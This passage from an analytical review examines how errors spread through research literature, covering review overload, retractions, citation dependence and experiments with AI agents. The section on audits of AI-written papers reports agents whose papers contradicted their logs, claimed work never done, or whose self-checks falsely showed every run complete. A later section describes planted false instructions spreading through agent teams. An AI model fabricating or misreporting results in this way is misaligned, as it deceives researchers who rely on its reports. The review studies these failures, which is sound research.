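Naito then considers an institution that caps the hours its reviewers work. Each year's backlog is last year's, plus the new work admitted, minus the work done. If demand grows at a compound rate and the cap stays fixed, the backlog stays bounded only if the share of demand admitted falls towards zero. At 30% growth, that share must halve about every 2.6 years. Otherwise the backlog grows without limit and, by Little's law, so does the delay.

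The effect on contamination depends on what happens to the unchecked submissions. If nobody uses them, they do no harm, but the sound work among them is lost along with the bad. If researchers build on them, as they do on preprints, F rises towards one and U towards m. Naito counts the errors that reviewers miss but not the later work those errors contaminate.

He proposes admitting ordinary submissions as usual and making people wait longer for each additional or unusually complex one. Under the parameter ranges he assumes, this postpones overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. He presents it as a stopgap and has not calibrated the model to any institution. His argument also excludes work that a machine can verify as correct.

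Some venues already limit submissions. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026, arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers before peer review, began limiting each submitter to two submissions a month. A limit per person stops total growth only if the number of submitters stops growing too.

### Signs of overload

Submissions are rising. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading AI conference, received 9,467 papers in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Those figures give an increase of 128%, or about 18% a year, rather than the "more than 220 percent" stated in the article. CVPR, a computer-vision conference, had 16,092 submissions in 2026, up 24% in one year, according to the Computer Vision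 Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026). The rise extends beyond AI. Achim cites publishers' reports that submissions rose in 2025 by about 20% at Elsevier and over 30% at Springer Nature, compared with growth of 4–6% a year in published papers over much of the twentieth century.

These figures give only the numerator of u. The number of possible reviewers also grows, since most authors can review. In data from a large submission system that Achim cites, the share of review invitations accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024, but the number of invitations more than doubled, so people agreed to at least as many reviews as before. Editors have to ask more people to get each review, which is a sign of strain but doesn't prove that capacity has shrunk. NeurIPS (2026) invited 1,021 people to review workshop proposals and recruited 353.

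A conference with a fixed decision date can't let its queue grow, so reviewers who are short of time skim. At least three reviewers assess each NeurIPS submission, yet GPTZero, a company that sells a citation checker, found at least 100 invented citations in 51 of 4,841 accepted papers from 2025. Like copied misprints, invented citations suggest that nobody looked up the reference, but they don't suggest that a paper's findings are wrong. Patent offices provide evidence from before the current wave of AI. Naito cites a study which found that examiners searched less and granted more patents when promotions left them fewer hours per application, and that those patents were less often valid.

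Peer reviewers usually don't repeat an experiment or rerun an analysis, so a field could review every paper on time and still have a long backlog of findings that nobody has tested.

The imbalance is easier to see in software, where teams normally review a change before adding it to a product. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a mid-sized company whose management told developers to double their output with AI. The review load also doubled, and AI review largely replaced human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) is a longitudinal study of a similar mandate. Developers surveyed for *Level Up!* blamed the extra burden on larger and more numerous changes, lower quality, pressure to produce, and developers taking too little responsibility for what they submit. The resulting fatigue can lead reviewers to check superficially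 or not at all. Such a team may have no visible backlog because the unchecked changes are already in the product.

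## Measuring error rate, reuse and delay

Anyone with a publication database can count how fast a field grows. The error rate, the number of load-bearing inputs and the detection lag are harder to measure, and most published figures turn out to describe a neighbouring quantity. (Figures below that carry no source are own calculations.)

### Which defects count

A defect in a result counts towards ε if a later result that relied on it would be false or unsupported because of the defect. For example, two swapped columns in a table count if others use the table, but a misspelt caption doesn't.

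The measured error rate also depends on the method of checking. Repeating an experiment shows whether the finding holds, but not whether a failure comes from the study itself or from something it built on. Replication therefore measures the contaminated share, which is higher than ε. In the running example, perfect replications of all new results would show that 9.5% of them are wrong, although ε is 5%. Comparing a paper with its own code and records reveals only the paper's own mistakes, as ε requires, but misses a badly designed experiment that the paper reports accurately.

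### Replications of human research

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The replications found a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 49% of the papers, no significant effect for 40%, and a significant effect in the opposite direction for 10%. The replication rate ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 ways of judging success.

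A replication can fail even when the original effect is real. The typical replication was almost certain to detect an effect as large as the one first reported. But the median correlation was 0.10 in the replications, compared with 0.25 in the originals, and smaller effects are easier to miss. Suppose the replications detected 80% of real effects and wrongly "confirmed" 2.5% of nonexistent ones. A success rate of 49% would then mean that about 40% of the original effects were not real.

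Whether an exaggerated effect counts as a defect depends on how later research uses it. The exaggeration may invalidate a study that relies on the effect's size, but not one that only needs the effect to exist. The figures also cover only positive findings in the social and behavioural sciences, and only those the teams could feasibly try to replicate. These figures are weak evidence of the error rate in chemistry or machine learning.

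### Audits of AI-written papers

AI agents can now run experiments and write them up on their own. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists, most of them at US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their papers. Nine agents attempted each one, producing 135 papers. An AI judge compared every paper with its code and logs, and 114 failed the integrity check. The judge found that 90 papers didn't match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work the agent had never done, with many papers having several of these faults. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed on 4 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 11. The other six agents failed on all of theirs.

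A single violation was enough to fail a paper, so the overall failure rate of 84% is not an estimate of ε. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-analyses the judgments and gives examples. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repetitions of an experiment that the agent ran nine times. Most work that built on those papers would probably still be valid. Some of the other errors it identifies, such as reporting the old method's result as the new method's, might invalidate later work.

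People also traced 256 numbers back to the agents' files. After adjustment for how the sample was chosen, roughly a quarter to a third of reported results had no support from the right source. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared somewhere in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, so checking only whether a number appears in the files misses most of these errors.

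The error rate depends heavily on the unit chosen. Each paper contains about 147 such numbers, so nearly every paper will have at least one that is unsupported, while someone who builds on a single typical number has perhaps a 30% chance of relying on an unsupported one. Headline numbers may be safer. The official judge checked only a few per paper, and those checks failed 8% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol, 14% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39–58% for the six weakest agents. These failure rates are probably the benchmark's closest figures to ε, since later work is most likely to use the headline numbers.

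A paper can also report its numbers faithfully and draw the wrong conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers and six days for each. They found no sign that it had hidden or misrepresented experiments, and it supplied code to reproduce every result. The original authors still rejected both of its papers. In one, the agent had tested a few signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". Work that relied on that conclusion would be unsupported, and checking the numbers would not reveal the problem.

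Claude Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers in the benchmark by Lee and colleagues. Kirgis and colleagues used different tasks and set-ups, and they defined a defect much more narrowly, as misrepresentation that made the conclusions more compelling rather than any mismatch between a paper and its records. Their reviewers also marked the papers down for dense writing and lack of originality, which don't make later results wrong. Their two papers are too few to estimate a rate. Even if both had been fatally flawed, the true rate could be as low as 16%.

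Other audits also found frequent errors, but they don't establish an overall error rate. Lee and colleagues cite one that found fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of coding-agent tasks. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites another that found incorrect or invented numbers in four of seven manuscripts, and a benchmark in which 34% of 231 runs failed or gave flawed output. Its designers built the tasks to elicit misconduct, so the 34% figure doesn't describe ordinary research.

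### Correcting for unreliable auditors

Auditors also make mistakes. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* summarises a test in which half of the cases were flawed. Auditors who saw only the manuscript judged 53.7% of cases correctly, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. With access to the records of the work, they judged 81.5% correctly. *FARS* (2026), which describes a system that generated 166 papers, accordingly asks human reviewers to check each manuscript against its code, logs and raw output.

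Even the better auditors would be misleading in a field with few errors. Suppose they are right 81.5% of the time about flawed and sound papers alike, and 5% of papers are flawed. They will flag 22% of papers, and four in five of the flagged papers will be sound. If their accuracy is known, the true share follows from

(share flagged − 0.185)/0.63,

where 0.185 is the chance of flagging a sound paper and 0.63 is the difference between the chances of flagging a flawed paper and a sound one. For auditors who see only the manuscript, that difference is 0.074. An error of one percentage point in the share flagged then becomes an error of more than 13 points in the estimate, compared with 1.6 points for auditors with the records. Reading more manuscripts is a very inefficient substitute for getting the logs.

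Planting known errors shows how many errors the auditors miss. If they find 12 of 20 planted errors and also 30 real ones, the real total is probably about 50. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports an experiment of this kind on AI reviewers, which accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers in some configurations. The method fails if planted errors are easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Nobody should plant false findings in the published literature, but a closed project can plant errors and remove them afterwards.

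Comparing two independent audits avoids the need to plant anything. If they find a and b flawed papers, with k in common, the estimated total is

a × b/k.

The second audit found k of the a papers already known to be flawed, so it presumably found the same fraction of the other flawed papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-graded 30 of the benchmark's papers with a second AI judge. The first judge had failed 24 of them and the second failed 18, with 17 in common. The formula gives an estimate of 25.4 flawed papers in total, and the judges had found 25 between them, so they seem to have missed almost none.

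This is too optimistic, because the judges followed the same instructions and read the same files, so they may well have overlooked the same errors. The formula also assumes that neither judge fails a sound paper. If the seven papers that only the first judge failed were actually sound, the total would be close to 18. People would have to examine those seven papers to determine which judge was right.

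### Why fabricated references don't measure ε

An audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, published in *The Lancet*, found 4,046 references to papers that don't exist, spread across 2,810 papers (CIDRAP, *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, 2026). In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one such reference. The figure for 2025 was one in 458, and by early 2026, counting papers from January and most of February, it had reached one in 277 (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

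Like the invented citations at NeurIPS, these references are evidence of carelessness rather than of wrong findings, since no author can have built on a paper that doesn't exist. About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two invented references. Exceptions include a 2025 paper on urinary surgery in which 60% of the 30 references checked were invented. Claims supported only by invented references are unsupported. But a paper whose references are all real can still report a wrong finding, and the share of papers affected, one in 277, is less than 0.4%, far below any of the failure rates in the replications above.

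The increase may be a useful warning that authors are checking less, but the audit could not determine the cause. Practical Neurology lists careless use of AI, paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts) and deliberate misconduct as possibilities. The auditors estimated that 91% of the references they flagged were fabricated, but they did not estimate how many fabricated references they missed.

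### How many citations are load-bearing

One could measure m directly by asking authors, for each reference, whether their conclusion would still stand if that reference turned out to be wrong. The available studies measure influence or importance instead. In the 1975 scheme that Simons uses, a paper's essential references are those "on which its findings depend", which is close to the right definition. The scheme also counts a tool or mathematical result from outside the paper's subject as essential if the research needs it. Such inputs are easy to overlook.

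*Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest survey, in which 9,380 authors rated the influence of 17,154 of their own references. They described 54% as having minor or very minor influence. The chance of major influence, such as on the choice of theory or method, was 6% for a reference with one citation and 21% for a reference with 10,000. Dependence on earlier results is therefore probably spread even more unevenly across papers than citations are.

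Jeong, Marinelli and colleagues (2026), in *The backbone of science*, had a language model read papers in five fields and pick out the references without which each paper would not have been possible. The share of citations it picked was fairly consistent, at 16–27% depending on the field and the wording of the instructions, but two similar sets of instructions led to quite different choices. If the two resulting lists are about equally long, only 41–52% of the references on one also appear on the other.

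The table applies each percentage to a list of 45 references, the average length in 2019. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019) summarises the study behind the second row, in which 69 of 465 citations were influential.

| Who decided, and on what basis | Share of references | Number in a list of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors, major influence (Teplitskiy and colleagues) | 6–21% | 3–9 |
| Researchers, influential or incidental (*What Do Citation Counts Measure?*) | 15% | 7 |
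| Language model, indispensable (Jeong and colleagues) | 16–27% | 7–12 |
| Language model, indispensable under both sets of instructions | about 8–13% | 4–6 |

A figure of three load-bearing inputs is at the bottom of this range, which seems reasonable because not every influential reference is load-bearing. Authors' reports of what influenced them can also be unreliable because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, authors may not notice an influence or may deny it out of professional jealousy.

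### Declared dependencies

Some AI projects record dependencies as the work happens. *GitSwarm* (Shah, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which many agents work on one problem through a shared repository. An agent that adds work must list the earlier contributions that informed it, including any from other lines of work. These lists form a dependency graph, so nobody has to reconstruct one from citations.

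On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy, later agents built on 94.7% of contributions. On average, the chosen solution descended from 82–93% of contributions, depending on the budget. On mathematical proofs, agents often used earlier attempts to verify and compare candidates, but the chosen proof did not descend from those attempts.

A contribution can be correct even if a dependency it declares is wrong. In a run with 100 contributions, the chosen program might descend from 87 of them. If the program were sound only when all 87 were correct, and 5% of contributions contained a mistake, it would be sound only about 1% of the time. The programs actually scored 79% on average at the largest budget. Agents can repair a mistake instead of inheriting it, and they may list work that merely gave them an idea. Shah and colleagues caution that the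 agents declare these links and that nobody has shown them to be causal. The average number of declared dependencies per contribution is therefore better read as an upper limit on m than as an estimate of it, unless agents forget to list something they used.

A shared repository also lets researchers measure ε for one type of result by repeating it more carefully. In one experiment, agents compared designs for a language model on 128 test examples. A later analysis found that this test misordered five of twelve pairs of models, while a test on 512 examples misordered only one. Agents had also rejected the design that eventually won because of the smaller test's results.

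### The detection lag

The Narayan, ALVA-31 and Wakefield cases stood for about seven years on average, but they are well-known cases, not a random sample. The replication project's papers were between seven and seventeen years old when its results came out, so any wrong finding among them that nobody had publicly rejected by then had stood for at least seven years. If lags were exponentially distributed with an average of two years, only about 3% of errors would survive that long.

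Averaging only the errors already found can greatly understate how long errors take to find. Suppose a field has produced results at a steady rate for ten years, the lags before errors are found are exponentially distributed, and the true average lag is ten years. People would have found only 37% of the errors, with an average lag of 2.8 years. If the true average were two years, the errors found would have an average lag of 1.5 years. A fivefold difference in the true average therefore appears as less than a twofold difference, because many of the errors that take longest to find are still undiscovered. The bias is worse in a growing field, where more of the errors are recent.

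*Survival analysis*, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, corrects for this by counting the unfinished cases as well. With exponential lags, the estimate is

L = total time that all the errors have stood/number of errors caught.

Suppose auditors examine a random sample of ten-year-old results and find ten wrong ones. Others had already exposed four of these, after 1, 2, 3 and 6 years, and the other six have stood for all ten years. The four caught errors stood for an average of three years, but the formula gives a mean of (12 + 60)/4 = 18 years. The six errors the auditors discovered must count as uncaught, because they would have stood for longer without the audit. If the exponential assumption is doubtful, the safest conclusion from this sample is that more than half of errors stand for over ten years.

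A quicker way to estimate L is to use the current literature. If an audit suggests that 40 of a field's live results are wrong, and people publicly reject eight wrong results a year, L is about 40/8 = 5 years. This estimate also assumes that an error's chance of discovery doesn't change as the error ages.

Some errors are never caught, which makes the average lag infinite. The models still work because U depends on F, the unvalidated share of inputs, and not directly on the average lag. If 30% of errors are never caught, F is at least 0.3 however old the inputs are, so with three inputs per result, U is at least 0.9.

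### Estimating U from a sample

Multiplying separate estimates of m and F compounds their uncertainties. If m is between 3 and 9 and L is between two and eight years, U could be anywhere from 0.5 to 4 in a field that grows like the running example. Counting unvalidated inputs directly is better and takes four steps.

1. Draw 100 new results at random.
2. List the load-bearing inputs of each one, including datasets and software that it doesn't cite.
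3. Mark an input as unvalidated if, when the new result used it, nobody had yet done a check that would have exposed an error in it.
4. Divide the number of unvalidated inputs by 100.

If reuse is uneven, the average must also give more weight to results that others build on. Peer review alone is rarely enough for the third step, and neither is a check by the original author. Lee and colleagues describe an agent that planned a set of experiments, accidentally left four out of its schedule, and wrote a checking program based on the same schedule, so the program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete.

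Suppose the count is 90, so that U is 0.9. If the number of unvalidated inputs per result follows a Poisson distribution, the standard error is √90/100, or about 0.095, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.1, so the sample can't show whether the field is above or below the threshold. Narrowing the interval to 0.8–1.0 would take about 350 results. If a few results have many unvalidated inputs and most have none, the interval is wider, and the standard error should be calculated from the spread in the sample instead of the Poisson formula.

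A larger sample doesn't correct errors of judgement. If the people counting are too strict about what counts as load-bearing, and find 90 unvalidated inputs when they should have found 108, U is really 1.08. Two people should therefore classify part of the sample independently.

Imperfect checks are just as serious. Suppose the 100 results have 300 load-bearing inputs, 90 unvalidated and 210 that have passed a check. If those checks miss 5% of errors, each checked input still counts as 0.05 of an unvalidated one. That adds 10.5 to the count and raises U from 0.9 to just over 1. If the checks miss 20% of errors, U is 1.32. Planting errors to measure what share the field's checks miss may therefore be a better use of time than extending the sample.

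## Testing the models against evidence

If errors pass from one result to the next, results that depend on a wrong one should be wrong more often than similar results that don't. A direct test would need a list of which results are wrong and which others depend on them. Publication records contain neither. They show retractions, which cover only some errors, and citations, most of which are not load-bearing. In experiments with AI agents, the researchers know where the error is because they planted it, but the "field" is a handful of agents working on one task. (Figures below that carry no source are own calculations.)

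### Retractions near other retractions

Retracted papers do cluster in the citation graph. *Patterns of retractions from 1981-2020* (2020) finds that 25.4% of retracted papers have been cited by at least one other paper that was also retracted. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) describes a larger analysis by Lou and colleagues, covering 775,000 articles that cite some 50,500 retracted papers. Journals had retracted 1.43% of those articles, 12 times the general rate. The share rose from 0.98% for articles with one retracted reference to 9.58% for articles with five.

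That pattern could arise without any error passing along a citation. Authors cite their own work, so one careless or dishonest author can account for both the cited and the citing paper. Paper mills also cite their own papers. A publisher that investigates a compromised special issue may retract many papers at once, and papers in the same issue tend to cite one another. Lou and colleagues compared the citing articles with the literature as a whole, and acknowledge that they can't tell whether citing retracted work raises the risk of retraction or whether something else, such as paper mills, causes both.

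Mohasel Arjomandi's own study was designed to rule out some of these explanations. It bases its predictions on the citation graph and known retractions as of January 2024, and fixes them before checking which papers journals retracted next. The test covers 10.5 million biomedical papers from 2015–2023 that no journal had yet retracted. About 2.1% cited at least one retracted paper. Between February 2024 and October 2026, journals retracted 4,323 of the 10.5 million, or 0.041%.

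| Retracted papers in the reference list | Later retracted, all papers | Later retracted, without reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.035% | 0.036% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.35% |
| 2 | 0.51% | 0.79% |
| 3–4 | 0.83% | 1.52% |
| 5 or more | 0.76% | 2.27% |

Overall, papers that cited a retracted paper were 8.8 times as likely to be retracted themselves as other papers. Comparing each paper only with others from the same journal and year reduces this ratio to about three (95% interval 2.73–3.27), so most of the crude excess comes from differences between journals. The ratio barely changes among papers with reference lists of similar length, so longer lists don't explain the remainder.

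Batch retractions matter more in some periods than in others. When Mohasel Arjomandi moved the starting date back to September 2023, just before a wave of mass retractions, the ratio fell to 1.27 for paper-mill retractions but stayed at 2.97 for all others. During the wave, a journal's past retraction rate predicted retractions much better than a paper's reference list did. Journals retracted 6.8% of the 1,000 papers ranked most at risk by journal retraction rate, compared with 1.1% of the 1,000 ranked most at risk by references.

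The threefold excess is consistent with inherited error, but self-citation and groups of authors who share bad habits could also produce it. A paper that a retracted one had cited was 3.76 times as likely to be retracted as others in its journal and year, so the association is at least as strong for cited papers as for citing ones. That fits clusters of bad papers citing one another, but it doesn't rule out inheritance. By Bayes' rule, if errors pass along a link, an error at either end raises the probability of an error at the other by the same factor.

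Even if inheritance explained the whole excess, it would account for few of the retractions. Journals later retracted 683 papers that had a retracted reference. If the true ratio were three, the reference would account for about 455 of these retractions, or 11% of all later retractions. In the running example, by contrast, about half of the contaminated results contain no mistake of their own.

The two figures are hard to compare because journals seldom retract a paper merely for relying on a bad one. If one citation in ten were essential to the citing paper's findings, about 10% of the papers with a single retracted reference would depend on that reference. Journals retracted only 0.27% of the papers in this group, so even if every retraction were for an inherited error, they would have retracted fewer than 3% of the affected papers. The follow-up was also short, at under three years, and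 the study counts a cited paper as bad only if a journal had retracted it by January 2024.

Retraction can be a poor measure of contamination, as reviews show. Reviews make up 70% of the papers with five or more retracted references, yet journals later retracted only about one in a thousand of them. Journals do not normally punish a review for summarising five retracted findings, even though it may well mislead its readers.

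### Past the first citation

Reading the papers avoids this reliance on retractions. In the network around the Narayan paper, van der Vet and Nijveen found that nearly all of the 57 direct citers repeated its claim, and every review but one presented its main finding as fact. Only two of the 57 showed any awareness of the dispute or the retraction. Most were already in the citation database two weeks after the retraction notice, but 20 were added over the following year. The claim disappears beyond the direct citers, although one of the ten more distant papers on the subject contains a sentence that could have come from the Narayan paper but cites a source outside the network.

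Van der Vet and Nijveen suggest that this is how citation should work. Anyone writing about the same protein and kind of cell death as a prominent *Nature* paper would know that paper and cite it directly, as a first-generation citer. A claim from an obscure journal might spread more slowly, but its readers could more easily lose track of where it came from.

This looks like a branching process that has many offspring in the first generation and none in the second. But the study tracks a recognisable claim, and an inherited error need not look like the original. In the seven-result graph, F could be wrong because of the labels in dataset A without mentioning labels. A paper can also draw on a flawed study without inheriting its error. One paper borrowed part of the Narayan team's experimental method, which may be sound even if the finding is not.

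### Why lost citations are a poor measure

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research*, reach the opposite conclusion about distance. Starting from 39,449 retracted papers, they followed citations outward for up to six steps and reported that the harm gets worse with each step. They define the harm to a paper as

1 − (its citations/average citations of comparable papers),

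where comparable papers come from the same journal, the same field and nearly the same year. For papers that cite a retracted one directly, the median harm is 11% in the second year after publication and 40% in the tenth. For papers six steps away, it is already 42–47% within the first four years.

A shortfall in citations does not show that a paper is wrong, because sound papers can go uncited and false findings can be widely cited. The calculation also compares a typical paper with an average, which is misleading because a few papers in any journal collect most of the citations and pull the average far above the median. Suppose ten sound papers receive 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 30 citations. The average is 5 and the median is 2, so the median "harm" is 60% even though none of the papers is connected to a retraction.

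This could explain both of the main findings. As papers age, more of them go a year without a citation, so yearly counts become more lopsided. In the tenth year, at least a quarter of the direct citers received no citations. The rise with distance could have a similar cause. Following citations six steps out from 39,449 papers takes in a great many ordinary papers, and the "harm" at that distance may be close to what any paper would show. If contamination were responsible, the harm should weaken with distance, because at each extra step the citing paper may not depend on the work it cites. Running the same calculation on papers with no link to a retraction would show how much of the effect is real.

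Papers that can't have inherited an error also lose citations when it leads to a retraction. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, found that after a retraction, the same author's earlier papers lose an average of 6.9% of their citations a year compared with closely matched papers. Some of those papers were up to a decade older than the retracted one. The loss disappears if the author reported the error. Readers seem to be reacting to the author's reputation. That may be reasonable, but the loss doesn't measure how far a particular mistake has spread.

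Not all studies find a loss. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) examined 1,666 retracted articles and found no effect on related papers linked to them by citation. Which of these studies is right about citations matters little for the contamination models.

### How well corrections spread

The simplest models assume that nobody builds on a result after it has been publicly rejected. Whether this is true depends on who hears about the rejection and how they respond.

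In *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, Memon, West and O'Connor (2025) start from a model by LaCroix and colleagues. In that model, each person in a network either hasn't heard of a false finding, believes it, or knows it was retracted. People share what they have recently learned, but only for a limited time, and only those who already believe the finding are interested in news of its retraction. Some people therefore believe the finding permanently, because by the time they hear of it, nobody around them is still talking about the retraction.

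In this model, a later retraction works better because news of it spreads through people who have heard the finding. Most people have heard it by then, whereas an early retraction has few people to spread through while the finding itself goes on spreading.

This is compatible with the contamination models, in which a longer detection lag always does more damage, because the LaCroix model measures what people believe at the end, while the contamination models measure how much they have built on the error in the meantime. A biologist who learns after eight years that a cell line is mislabeled will stop using it, but the experiments from those eight years will remain in the literature.

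Memon and colleagues could not vary the delay in real life, so they tested a related prediction, that well-known findings are easier to retract. They compared 5,256 retracted papers with papers from the same journal, year and discipline that had the same number of citations before the retraction. The most cited papers lost the most citations after retraction, which is almost inevitable because they had more to lose. The relative loss is a better test, and it was also larger for papers with more than 30 earlier citations than for those with one to eight (p = 0.03), although neighbouring groups did not differ reliably. Highly cited papers also got more online attention when they were retracted.

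Memon and colleagues found that the delay itself made no significant difference to online attention once they accounted for earlier citations. This is consistent with the LaCroix model, in which delay helps only by making a finding better known. If well-known findings are easier to withdraw, the errors that persist will tend to be in results that fewer people use, which is good for fields where some results are reused far more than others.

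Retraction reduces a paper's use but does not end it. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2021) cites a study of 250 retracted articles, 240 of which were cited less after retraction. In Mohasel Arjomandi's data on 11,788 papers, the papers that were later retracted had about 1.3 times as many citations as comparable papers before retraction and 0.47 times as many two years after it. They therefore kept about 36% of the citations they would have had if the earlier ratio had held.

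Suppose researchers keep relying on a result at 36% of the former rate for ten years after it is rejected, and then stop. In the running example, U would rise from 0.50 to 1.07, just enough for runaway contamination, even though people find errors as quickly as before.

This is probably too pessimistic, because people whose conclusions depend on a result have more reason to check its status than people who mention it in an introduction. But few citing authors show any sign of knowing that a paper has been retracted. Hsiao and Schneider found that only 5.4% of the passages citing a paper after its retraction mention the retraction, as Mohasel Arjomandi reports.

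Direct warnings have had limited success. Huang and colleagues describe a trial in which researchers sent warnings about 88 articles that had cited retracted work. Authors replied about half of the articles and took corrective action on 11, or one in eight. If that is the share of links that people can effectively trace, it is well below the one third that would end every line of errors at R = 1.5 in Bertoin's model. Some of the other 77 articles may not have needed correcting.

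Public rejection can also come long after someone has spotted the problem. The Scientist reports on 172 clinical trial papers that critics flagged to journals in 2019. Where editors acted, the notices appeared an average of five years after publication, not counting cases still open.

### Planting errors among AI agents

Teams of AI agents make controlled experiments possible. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false statement, an outdated notice about where some data had moved, in the instructions of a team's first agent. They then counted how many agents adopted it in each round. An agent counted if it relied on the statement, even without saying so, but not if it repeated the statement only to reject it. This test is close to the definition of a load-bearing input.

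They tested six popular frameworks for running such teams. In five, every agent ended up adopting the error, even though some teams included a reviewer or tester. In two of the frameworks, an error that started at the central agent reached the whole team, while one that started at an outlying agent reached 9.7% of the team in one framework and 15.9% in the other. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a mistake in a heavily reused result is far more likely to have lasting effects.

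Xie and colleagues describe the spread with an epidemic model. If sᵢ is the probability that agent i currently accepts the error, then one round later it is

(1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ)].

The first term is the chance that the agent had already accepted the error and still does, where δ is the chance of dropping it. The second is the chance that the agent had not accepted the error but now does, because at least one agent j that sends it messages passed the error on. Each agent j that accepts the error passes it on with probability β. The best-fitting β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 and the best-fitting δ from 0 to 0.025, depending on how the team was organised. Even at the highest δ, an agent would keep the error for 40 rounds on average, while some whole teams adopted it within three, so these teams resemble research fields with almost no checking.

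The model predicts early growth if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of who sends messages to whom. This condition does not work for dependency graphs. In any graph without loops, such as a one-way chain of agents, ρ is zero, so the condition predicts no growth, but an error at the start of a chain can still reach every agent after it. The model's close fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ separately for each type of team, using the same curves they then compared with the model. Predicting a new team's curve from the others would be a harder test.

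A planted instruction probably spreads more easily than an ordinary mistake, because agents are supposed to follow their instructions. When Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as a plain message instead, it reached the final output in fewer than 12% of runs for most combinations of framework and task, but in 47% of runs for one combination.

Xie and colleagues also tried adding a checker between the agents. It splits each message into separate claims, sends back any that contradict a claim it has already confirmed, and can look up outside evidence on the uncertain ones. They report that it kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. The checker keeps its own record of confirmed claims and can stop a new claim before any agent builds on it, whereas an agent given the title of reviewer reads the same messages as the others and may simply accept them.

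### What the 17-fold figure measures

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, keeping the computing budget about equal. They report that teams of independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, while teams with a central coordinator that can check the other agents' work amplify them by a factor of 4.4.

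These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, judging by the text the agents generate, and are not reproduction numbers. A team fails only about 1.1–1.3 times as often as a single agent. The independent agents never exchange messages, and a program joins their answers without comparing them, so an error can pass from an agent to the final answer but not to another agent.

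*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares the same figures with a theorem about independent errors. If n agents each do part of a task, each fails with probability p, and one uncaught error spoils the whole, then the team is like a field without checking, and its chance of failure is at most np. If a coordinator catches a share d of the errors, the limit falls to n(1 − d)p. Kim and colleagues were measuring extra work, so their figures can't be used to estimate d. If they could, the drop from 17.2 to 4.4 would mean that the coordinator catches about 74% of errors.

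Their task scores are more mixed evidence about central checking. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator succeeded 63% of the time and single agents 35%, so the teams failed a little over half as often. On a planning benchmark in Minecraft, the teams failed 1.7 times as often as single agents. The planning tasks needed only a short sequence of steps, and the coordinator split them into unnecessary subtasks, such as asking one agent to look up a recipe and another to inspect an inventory that every agent could see. A coordinator assigns work as well as checking it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

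### Simulated research communities

A simulation can in principle record whether each result is true and everything that depends on it. The largest recent example, *Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has a different purpose. It uses language models to play over 40,000 researchers in 61 simulated worlds. These simulated researchers choose topics, submit papers, review one another, compete for grants and drop out if their money runs out.

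The simulated researchers submit real papers from an existing collection instead of producing their own findings. Jin and colleagues chose this approach so that errors in machine-written papers would not dominate the outcome. Reviewers see a title, an abstract and a list of topics, and each conference accepts the papers with the highest average scores. None of these steps depends on whether a paper is correct, so the simulation can't show how errors spread.

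When only the number of researchers grows in the simulation, each active reviewer handles 2.07 reviews, about the same as the baseline of 2.25, because new authors are also new reviewers. When authors can resubmit rejected papers, the load rises to 6.64. These resubmissions resemble the returning work in the queue models, except that the reviewers' own rejections create them. Allowing more submissions per project can increase output while shrinking the pool of experienced reviewers. Doubling the number allowed raises the number of accepted papers by 63–69% in simulated worlds made up only of universities, but with a fixed supply of grants, it cuts the share of the original researchers still active after ten years from 39% to 24%.

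To test the contamination models, the simulation would need a hidden true-or-false label for each paper, a rule for how false inputs spoil later papers, and reviewers with some chance of noticing errors. It could then show whether the formulas for U still work when authors react to rejection and reviewers get tired, though the rate at which errors pass from one paper to the next would still be an assumption.

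### Software packages

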